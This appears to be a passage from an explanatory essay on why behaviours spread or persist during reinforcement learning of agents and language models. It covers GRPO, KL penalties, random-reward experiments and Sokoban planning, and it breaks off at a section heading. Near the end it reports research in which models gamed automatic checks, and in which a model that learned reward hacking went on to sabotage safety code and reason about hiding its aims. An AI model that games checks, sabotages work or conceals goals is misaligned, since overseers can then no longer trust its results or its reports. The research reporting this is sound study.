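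Many language-model developers take the baseline from a group of answers to the same question. One popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) works through the case of three sampled answers. When all three earn the same reward, REINFORCE still changes the policy, but GRPO does not.

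A baseline removes drift completely only if reward doesn't vary for other reasons. Suppose a faulty conveyor belt makes half of all shifts fail, so that the reward is 1 or 0 and the exact baseline is 0.5. If the robot passes on the left and the belt works, θ rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and p goes from 0.50 to 0.56. If the belt fails, p drops to 0.44. Averaging over more rollouts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In a model of training from *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026), the noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

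### Competition between equally good actions

Two actions can earn the same reward and still get different pushes. Suppose a robot can go left or right around a shelf and deliver ten parcels either way, or enter a dead end and deliver five. It goes left with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.2, and into the dead end with probability 0.4. Its average reward is 8, so left and right both have an advantage of 2. The push on left is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the push on right is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so training raises the probability of left relative to right.

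Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for softmax policies. For two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

p(i) × A(i) − p(j) × A(j).

When outcomes have equal, positive advantages, the likelier one gains more probability, which makes the next push towards it stronger. The paper describes the eventual collapse onto a few outcomes as unavoidable. By its formula, however, the push depends on some worse outcome still being possible. The push weakens as the robot takes the dead end less often, and if every route had scored the same from the start, all the advantages would have been zero.

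*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO and tests it on a very small policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. Even when the three correct outputs started with equal probability, chance differences in sampling grew until an arbitrary one of them had nearly all the probability. When they started with unequal probabilities, the most probable one came to dominate faster and more predictably. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the reward curve would not have shown that the other correct outputs were disappearing.

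A lost alternative is also hard to recover, because the program can reward only the outputs it samples. If an output has probability 0.001 and the program samples eight answers at a time, the output appears in fewer than 1 per cent of groups.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar disagree about the expected change. In their analysis, GRPO on average preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, and only noise from finite batches drives the policy towards a few of them. The disagreement seems to come from how each team models an update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use an equation from evolutionary theory in which an answer's growth rate depends only on its advantage, so equally good answers grow at the same rate. When each answer has its own softmax value, the update also depends on the answer's current probability, which favours answers that are already common. A large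 network may not behave exactly like either model.

The training method also affects how a model divides probability among equally good answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, quickly concentrates on one of them. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to equalise the probabilities of good answers. So two developers could start from the same model, reward the same things and end up with models that have different habits. A difference in reward doesn't explain which of the equally good answers became common in any of these cases.

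### Shared values and transfer

In a neural network, how much an update in one situation changes behaviour in another depends on how similarly the network represents the two.

In a small example of the effect, the robot represents each floor by two numbers and has an adjustable weight for each. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score for slowing down, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. A wet floor is represented by the vector (1, 0) and a dry, shiny floor by (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and their overlap (dot product) is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

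Both weights start at zero, so the robot slows down half the time on either floor. Slowing down on wet floors saves parcels, so training raises the first weight to 1. The score on wet floors is now 1, and the probability of slowing down is 0.73. On dry, shiny floors, the score has risen to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69, although the robot has never been rewarded for slowing down there. Any update made on wet floors changes the score on dry, shiny floors by 0.8 times as much as it changes the score on wet floors.

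Training could teach the robot to treat the two floors differently. With weights of 1 and −1.33, the score is still 1 on the wet floor but about 0 on the dry one. If slowing down on dry floors reduced the number of parcels delivered, updates there would push the weights toward these values. If it doesn't, the updates don't push the weights that way, and the habit can remain indefinitely. If the two floors looked identical to the robot, no weights could give them different scores.

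Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a version of this rule for any network. When the program updates on one answer j, the log-probability of another answer i changes by approximately

step size × advantage of j × overlap of i and j.

Each answer has a list of numbers showing how its log-probability responds to a change in each of the network's parameters, and the overlap between two answers compares their lists. Rewarding one answer makes the other more probable if the overlap is positive and less probable if it is negative.

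They also measured these overlaps for correct solutions to competition mathematics problems written by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. Solutions that used the same method overlapped much more than solutions that used different methods, whose overlaps were weak or negative. Rewarding one algebraic solution should therefore make other algebraic solutions more likely. This is evidence that transfer follows resemblances people can recognise, at least among whole solutions. It doesn't show how far a small verbal habit spreads.

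### Habits that survive from the base model

If a neutral action gets no push, its probability should stay where it was when reinforcement learning began.

Even a harmful habit can last a long time if the agent almost never tries anything else. Suppose the robot is silent in the passage with probability 0.001. Silence has an advantage of almost 1, but its push is only 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. If the robot were silent half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, roughly 250 times as large. The reward for silence is the same in both cases, but a robot that almost always sounds its horn rarely earns it.

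Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its base model. For each output y, let π0(y) be its probability under the base model and π(y) its probability under the trained one. The program then maximises

average of R(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π0(y)),

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

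At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires R(y) − β × log(π(y) / π0(y)) to be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π0(y) × exp(R(y) / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward. If two outputs earn the same reward, the tilt is the same for both, and they keep exactly the odds that they had in the base model.

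Suppose a chatbot's base model opens 90 per cent of its answers with a compliment. If the reward is the same with or without one, the perfectly trained chatbot still opens 90 per cent of its answers that way. If answers without a compliment earn 0.2 more and β is 0.1, the share falls. The original odds against a compliment are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. The reward difference multiplies these odds by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, giving new odds of 0.82 and a 0.45 probability of no compliment. The perfectly trained chatbot therefore still opens 55 per cent of its answers with a compliment, even though compliments lower its reward.

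The result depends heavily on β. The chatbot leaves out the compliment 86 per cent of the time with β = 0.05, and more than 99 per cent of the time with β = 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy once the gap between it and the second-best is large enough compared with β. But *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that every output that was possible in the base model keeps some probability at the exact optimum, so the compliment never disappears completely.

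The penalty also counteracts drift. When a policy has drifted towards one of two equally rewarded actions, the reward does not push it back, but the penalty pulls it towards the original probabilities. A strong penalty should therefore leave an agent with more behaviours inherited from the original policy and fewer that arose by chance during training.

### Costs that make a neutral behaviour harmful

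Whether a behaviour is neutral depends on everything that affects the reward. Pausing at empty crossings doesn't lower the warehouse robot's reward, because the robot still delivers all ten parcels with time to spare. If the engineers deducted 0.01 points for every second of a shift, forty pauses of five seconds would lower the reward by 2 points. Each pause would then have a negative advantage, and training would tend to make the robot pause less.

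Discounting can have a similar effect. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, a reward of 10 is worth 9.04 when it comes ten steps later, so any behaviour that delays the reward lowers the agent's return. Penalties for using energy, fuel or computing time would also count against useless activity.

The usual penalty for language models is on length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common rule under which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1 minus a small amount for each token (a word or piece of a word). At 0.0001 points per token, a correct answer of 500 tokens scores 0.95 and one of 2,000 tokens scores 0.80. Useless text therefore lowers the score of a correct answer but has no effect on a wrong one, which scores 0 at any length.

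Simple length penalties often reduce accuracy, according to the same paper. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the penalty falling equally on every token, which discourages sound reasoning as well as padding. On average, the policy gradient still distinguishes the two. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a reasoning step that raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points and adds 0.01 to the penalty still raises the expected reward by 0.04. But when a single answer scores below the baseline, the update discourages its useful steps along with its useless ones, and it may take many rollouts to separate them.

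Without a penalty for long reasoning, training may put little pressure on a model to stop. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) studied six reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that the models generally kept or improved their answers as they continued reasoning. Stopping at the best possible point would have raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for models with 7 billion. If longer reasoning rarely spoils an answer, a reward based only on correctness will rarely discourage it.

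### The claim that reward makes models overthink

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about long reasoning. They argue that rewarding only the outcome makes overthinking optimal, and offer this as the reason models keep writing long after they could have answered correctly. Their theorem is that under such a reward, no policy with a finite expected stopping time is optimal.

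In their model, solving a problem requires K successful steps. At each moment, the policy can attempt a step, produce idle text that achieves nothing, or stop and answer. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, independently of earlier attempts. The reward is 1 if the policy has at least K successes when it stops and 0 otherwise. There is no limit on length, and further reasoning never undoes earlier progress.

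The proof starts with any policy that has a finite expected stopping time and modifies it. Whenever the original policy would stop too early, the modified policy keeps attempting progress until it has K successes. Every attempt has the same chance of success, p, so the modified policy eventually reaches K successes with probability 1. According to the proof, the original policy makes some finite number of attempts, M. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M, so the original policy sometimes gives a wrong answer and can't be optimal.

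The proof's last step is wrong for a policy that can observe its own progress. Suppose K = 3 and p = 0.5, and the policy attempts progress at every step until its third success. It always answers correctly and needs six attempts on average. The proof treats the number of attempts as independent of their results, but this policy stops because of the results, and it never stops after a series of failures. The changed policy in the proof is also a counterexample. It always succeeds, and its expected stopping time is finite because it adds at most K / p attempts on average to a policy whose expected stopping time was already finite.

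The argument does work for a policy that can't tell whether it has succeeded. If one success is enough and each attempt has a probability p of 0.5 of succeeding, five attempts give a 96.9 per cent chance of a correct answer and ten give 99.9 per cent. Another attempt always raises the chance a little, so no stopping point is best. A real model is probably somewhere between these cases, since it can check its work but may do so wrongly. Checking again can therefore help, at least when it isn't penalised.

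Even then, the argument supports only further attempts at progress. Idle text doesn't change the chance of success, so its advantage is zero and the reward gives it no expected push. An optimal policy can write a hundred idle sentences before answering, or none. If a trained model writes a lot of idle text, something else must explain it, such as the base model, drift or an overlap with useful reasoning.

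Zhai and colleagues' proposed remedy doesn't depend on the theorem. They subtract λ × T from the reward, where T is the number of steps and λ is the penalty per step. With K = 3, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the six attempts reduce the reward by 0.06 on average. Ten idle steps would reduce it by another 0.10 without helping, so the best policy leaves them out. But if λ is too large, the best policy is to give up immediately. At λ = 0.2, for example, the penalty for the six attempts would be 1.2, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. Zhai and colleagues also suggest a length budget that grows with the difficulty of the problem, or a separate reward for each verified step of progress.

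### What holds at the optimum and before it

Suppose an agent has reached an exact optimum for its reward, with no penalty for diverging from the base model. No action it takes in a situation it reaches can have a better alternative, because switching would raise its score. The horn would be gone, along with every other habit that lowers the score even slightly.

An optimal policy can keep any habit that doesn't affect its score. Lochab and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, any policy that gives only right answers is optimal, whether it always gives the same one or varies them. Any habit can also remain in a situation that the agent never reaches, because it has no effect on the score there. So optimality rules out behaviour that lowers the score, but it doesn't show that any particular behaviour is useful.

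An investigator also cannot find the useful behaviours of an optimal agent by looking for positive advantages. Advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, and an optimal robot always takes the passage, so taking it has an advantage of zero, the same as going left of the pillar. The difference appears only if someone forces the robot to act differently. It delivers four fewer parcels if it has to avoid the passage, but loses none if it has to go right of the pillar.

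Proofs that training reaches an optimum have demanding conditions. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2019 that softmax policy gradient training approaches the best policy as the number of updates grows without limit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) explains that this result requires the exact gradient and some probability of starting in every possible situation. The result doesn't guarantee that the warehouse robot will learn the best policy, because the robot starts every shift in the same place and its engineers stop training after a limited number of shifts.

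In such a finite run, the guarantee applies only to the average update at each step. A behaviour tends to become more frequent in situations where its advantage is positive and less frequent where it is negative. But chance can outweigh a small advantage, parameters shared across situations can spread a behaviour to ones where it does harm, and a habit that the agent almost never departs from may hardly change. Many methods also clip large updates, which can bias the average update even when rewards are random. An engineer therefore can't infer from a behaviour's frequency at the end of training that it ever raised reward.

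The published theorems concern small or idealised policies, so applying them to a habit like paying compliments, which involves many words in many situations, is an inference. The causal reading of advantage, the explanation of why the two analyses of GRPO disagree, and the counterexample to the overthinking theorem are also inferences, although anyone can check the counterexample against the paper's definitions. The calculations show that neutral behaviours can spread and persist under reward, but finding out how often this happens in a large network, and how strong the effect is, takes experiments on real training runs.

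## Experiments that change or randomise the reward

To test whether a behaviour arises only if it increases reward, engineers can train an agent with a reward that doesn't depend on its actions. Suppose the warehouse engineers stop counting parcels and instead toss a coin at the end of each shift, giving the robot a point for heads. Training continues to update the robot, but its actions can't affect the score. If it still sounds its horn more and more often, the increase can't be because the horn raises the score.

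The habit can still drift up or down by chance in any single run, so the engineers have to repeat the training many times and average the results. Drift should leave the average roughly where it started, so a clear rise must come from something else, such as the training method.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

B. F. Skinner fed pigeons regardless of what they did in *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept eight birds hungry and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock moved a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals. Six of the birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on when they occurred. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

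Skinner explained the habits as accidental reinforcement. Although turning never produced food, a bird that happened to be turning when food arrived turned more often afterwards, which made it more likely to be turning when food next arrived. On this account, the habits came from drift, like the warehouse robot's preference for one side of the pillar.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) but kept much more detailed records, noting what each pigeon did from second to second between feedings. Some birds received food on a timer, at fixed or irregular intervals, and others had to peck for it. With food at fixed intervals, the birds' behaviour fell into two groups. Soon after a feeding, they did things like turning and walking along the wall. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked, usually at the wall near the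 feeder, whether or not they had to peck to get food.

Accidental reinforcement doesn't explain this well. It should have given different birds different habits, but most ended up pecking. Early in training, birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when the food came. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking later replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that much of what Skinner saw was typical of the species, because hungry pigeons peck when they expect food.

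The two studies show that a behaviour can become more frequent without earning reward for different reasons. Skinner's results were compatible with both drift and an existing tendency, and researchers needed comparisons between birds and a record of the order of events to distinguish the two. Pigeons also see and eat their reward, so food can trigger pecking directly. In ordinary training, a language model never observes its reward, which affects only the weight update. Random reward is therefore a cleaner test for a language model than for a pigeon.

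### Random reward in mathematics training

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with several different rewards. They used GRPO with 16 sampled answers per question and no penalty for moving away from the base model. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score rose with every reward they tried:

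| Reward | Which answers earned a point | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that matched a wrong answer the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

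Random reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct reward, although it took longer. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random reward penalises about as many correct answers as it reinforces, and rewarding correct answers by chance therefore doesn't explain the gain. Shao and colleagues also changed the chance of a reward to 70, 30 and 0.1 per cent, and the model eventually improved by 15 to 20 points each time. When the chance was zero, all answers earned the same reward, so GRPO made no updates and the score stayed the same.

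Other models gained much less. Random reward left Llama and OLMo models about the same or made them worse. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 training steps to improve. The benefit also depended on the test. On the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than correct reward changed the larger Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

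Some of the gain may also reflect a poor starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, greatly lowered the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could reach without the template. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the initial score.

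### What happened to code-style reasoning

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, though it could not run the code. It would write a short program and then predict its output. With random reward, this share rose gradually to 95.6 per cent. With the incorrect-answer and format rewards, the share reached about 90 per cent within 15 steps.

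The code was useful to this model. On MATH-500, its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and, according to the paper's table, 35.0 per cent of the time without it. The model might have used code on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. They also trained the model with a reward for including the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. Within 20 steps, it wrote code in more than 99 per cent of its answers, and its accuracy rose too.

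In the random-reward runs, writing code helped the model solve problems, but the reward did not cause the habit, because an answer with code was no more likely to earn a point than one without. The same habit can do harm in other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2 per cent of its answers before reinforcement learning, and making it start with Python cut its accuracy from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent. Training with correct reward made it write less code, and nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it switched to ordinary language.

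Drift is hard to rule out as the reason for the rise in code. In the standard model of genetic drift, a neutral variant found in 65 per cent of a population has a 65 per cent chance of eventually replacing all the others. If training drifts similarly, a rise from 65 to 95.6 per cent in one run would not be surprising. The average over many runs would be better evidence, since drift alone should leave it close to 65 per cent.

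### Clipping as the explanation

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a rule in GRPO, systematically favours habits the model already has. GRPO usually makes several small updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far these can change each token's probability. At the usual setting of 0.2, once a token's probability is more than 20 per cent above its value at the start of the batch, a high score can't push it further up, but a low score can still push it down. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes remain. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside the limits, but outside them the average push is back towards the starting value.

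This pull can lower the probability of an unlikely token after a chance rise, but not that of a very likely one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, clipping pulls down a token with a probability of 0.02 once it rises above 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible. Over many batches, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write, including Python.

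To test the idea, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in some runs and, in others, arranged the batches so that the limits never applied. With clipping, random reward increased both accuracy and the use of code. Without it, they found no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. In their 2025 paper they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation.

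Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens at any point in training. The model's choices became more predictable with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in both cases. If these results are right, clipping isn't necessary for the gains.

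Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than their experiments, because with random rewards the ordinary signal is noise that averages zero, and a much smaller bias can still matter over many answers. Suppose the noise on each answer were 17 times as large as a bias that always pointed the same way. The total bias grows in proportion to the number of answers, but independent noise grows only with its square root, so the two would be equal after about 290 (17²) answers. Real corrections don't all point the same way, so it would probably take longer.

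### Memorised problems as the explanation

Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none exactly and answered only 2 per cent correctly. This difference is hard to explain without memorisation.

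To see whether memorisation also explains the gains from random reward, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps. Correct reward, graded by how close the answer was, steadily improved Qwen's performance. Random reward made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement. When they rewarded the model for being wrong, its performance quickly collapsed. They conclude that random reward helps Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. They attribute this to clipping, which favours the memorised answers because they are likely from the start.

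*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by identifying layers in the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that memory produced the gains, so the paper isn't independent evidence that it did.

The arithmetic experiment also has a weakness. Unlike those in MATH-500, the new problems are long calculations, often with many decimal places in the answer, and Qwen almost never got one exactly right. Random reward may have failed because the problems were unfamiliar or because they were too hard.

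### Model strength as the explanation

Chen and colleagues argue that random reward helps a model that already solves most of its training problems and destabilises one that finds them too difficult. They trained a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. With random reward and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150 when the updates became too large. With clipping, it made gains similar to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When they trained the 7B model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

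These results show the effect isn't unique to Qwen. They don't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the Llama base model and its teacher model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. But the failure of the smaller Qwen model suggests that training on the problems isn't enough to produce the effect.

Chen and colleagues' mathematical model doesn't explain why a strong model would improve under random reward. It compares the total advantage that correct answers would get from an accurate reward with what they get from a random one, before GRPO divides by the spread. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, accurate reward gives them a total advantage of 8 × (1 − 8/16) = 4. If 14 are correct, the total is 14 × (1 − 14/16) = 1.75. The paper calls the shortfall under random reward "damage". Average damage is smaller for the stronger model, but in both cases it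 equals the entire advantage that accurate reward would have given. Random reward therefore gives correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is, so the strong models' gains need another cause. The calculation may explain why strong models are more stable under random reward.

### Where the dispute stands

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call the question open and note that the rival experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

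Work from the second half of 2026 reports that the effect of random reward also depends on the training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random reward on a broad range of prompts made a model's outputs more varied and caused a catastrophic loss of ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math improves under random reward when trained on mathematics, but when trained on WildChat prompts it barely improves on one mathematics test and gets worse on another. The same paper suggests that clipping may affect training stability without being necessary for every gain, which would reconcile some of the conflicting results.

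The three explanations are partly compatible. Clipping may explain how updates strengthen a habit, memorisation may explain what they bring out, and the model's strength may determine whether the result is an improvement. Training on new problems that Qwen already solves most of the time would help to separate memorisation from strength. If random reward worked there, memorised answers couldn't be the reason. None of the explanations implies that writing Python earned the model more reward in the random runs, since the reward didn't depend on the answers. A summary of the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as controls, to show how much of an improvement occurs without useful feedback.

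### Rewarding one behaviour and watching for others

Randomising the reward removes every way it could cause a behaviour. An experimenter can instead reward one particular behaviour and observe the effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Egashira and colleagues, who trained a model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain word. When the word was "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for an accurate checker. When the answer had to open with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The harm depended on how often the model used the word at the start of training and on how much advantage the word gave, as the policy gradient predicts. When the fault occurred only half the time, the model never learned to exploit it.

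Rewarding a behaviour in training doesn't determine what an agent will do elsewhere. In a well-known example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it and carried on to the end. They had learned to run right because it led to the coin in training, and they kept doing so in levels where it was useless. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often. The reward was always for reaching the coin, but in the original levels an agent that simply went right could earn the same reward as one that sought the coin.

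In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, choosing ones on which cheating was possible. The model learned to pass the automatic checks without doing the work, and received reward for doing so.

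At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming checks. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing well behaved while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with fictional people who had harmful plans. Training had never rewarded any of this misbehaviour, so it was a by-product of rewarding the cheating. The figures don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary training, because the researchers had selected vulnerable tasks and told the model about the cheats beforehand.

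MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the task instructions. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The checks and the way the model earned its reward stayed the same, so a difference in reward is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers suggest that the base model had learned from text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakened the association. This fits the shared-parameter calculation, in which an update spreads further between behaviours that the network represents similarly. A harmless habit, such as mentioning creatures, might spread for the same reason.

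Ordinary safety training only partly helped. After practising good behaviour in ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked more independently. Tests for this kind of spread therefore have to include situations that were not used in training.

### How a changed reward changes the training path

A new reward also changes which situations an agent reaches, and this can make a by-product look useful. With the normal reward, the warehouse robot went from sounding its horn in 22.5 per cent of shifts to 60 per cent, because it learned to use the narrow passage every time. With the coin toss, the robot has no reason to use the passage more often, so the figure stays near 22.5 per cent when averaged over many runs. An engineer who compared the two figures might conclude that the horn had earned reward, when the robot had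 earned it by using the passage.

Code became more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers under random reward, but this doesn't show that reward played no part in the increase under correct reward. Answers with code were more often right, so in the correct-reward run code could also have become more common because it raised the score. In that run, code first became much more frequent, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The random-reward run never went through that later stage.

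Even a narrower change to the reward can lead training to strengthen different behaviours. Shao and colleagues gave no points to any answer that contained the word "python" but otherwise left the rewards unchanged. With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, as expected if code had caused the original gain. With the incorrect-answer reward, it improved on MATH-500 as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training had strengthened other helpful behaviours instead, such as repeating itself less. If so, code could still have contributed to the original gain, even though the model didn't need it to improve in the new run.

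*Probe with Participation Trophies* reduces this problem by training two models on the same answers with the same random rewards. Neither model's outputs affect its training data, so any difference in what they learn must come from the models themselves. Engineers studying a single agent could similarly save a copy partway through training and continue training from it with two different rewards. The two copies would start with the same habits, but after the first few updates they would produce different rollouts, so the comparison would again be between two training histories.

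## Experiments that take a behaviour away from a finished agent

Experiments on a finished agent take much less computation than new training runs. An experimenter can prevent a behaviour and measure how much reward the agent loses, or guess what the behaviour provides, supply it in another way, and see whether the agent stops doing it. If the warehouse robot slows down before a dark aisle, perhaps to give its camera time to adjust, the engineers can hold its speed constant and count the parcels it drops, or install a lamp in the aisle and see whether it still slows down.

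Both designs test whether a behaviour is useful now, and neither can show that reward caused it. The robot now needs to pause at the crossings to avoid collisions, but reward never made the pause more frequent. The two designs can also give different results. If the engineers take the second robot off the floor, the first will still pause, because the sight of a crossing triggers the habit. Providing the benefit of a behaviour in another way will stop the behaviour only if the agent adjusts it to its circumstances.

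### An agent that walks in circles

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

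The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box. This loses points and doesn't bring the puzzle closer to a solution, but Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent does it to gain time to work on the puzzle. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries its internal activity from one step to the next, so it can keep working on the same problem for several steps.

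They tested the idea by giving the agent extra time before it could move. During what they call a thinking step, the agent sees the same picture again and its chosen move has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early circles that otherwise occurred, and 60 per cent in a smaller network that computes less at each step. They also held the agent still when it was about to walk a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the circle. That is long enough to solve half of the ordinary levels.

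The extra time also improves play. Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent, largely by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too soon. Thomas Bush and colleagues confirmed that thinking steps help a separate agent of the same type, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A circle of six steps costs 0.6 points, so with 10 points for finishing, it pays for itself if it raises the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points. (This ignores the smaller rewards and the lower weight that training gives to later ones.)

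The thinking steps alone don't prove that circling is useful. An agent with no plan yet might wander aimlessly until its internal activity settles, and extra time would stop that too. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plans, as read from its internal activity, were worse at the start of a circle than at the same moment in other levels. The plans also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60, but a poor plan has more room to improve.

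A second training experiment is more convincing. The original agent had no way to stand still, so the researchers trained new agents that could wait, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points per step. Agents waited more when the penalty was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent circling or waiting stayed about the same. If the circling had been aimless, there would have been little reason for training to replace it with waiting, which also loses points. Unlike the experiment with thinking steps, this one provides evidence about reward cause as well as current use.

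Some circles don't seem to help the agent plan. About a quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps, and the researchers think a small fraction are accidents. The agent also circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable, when planning can no longer help. Treating all circling as one behaviour would give a muddled answer about its purpose.

### A loan officer that answers at once

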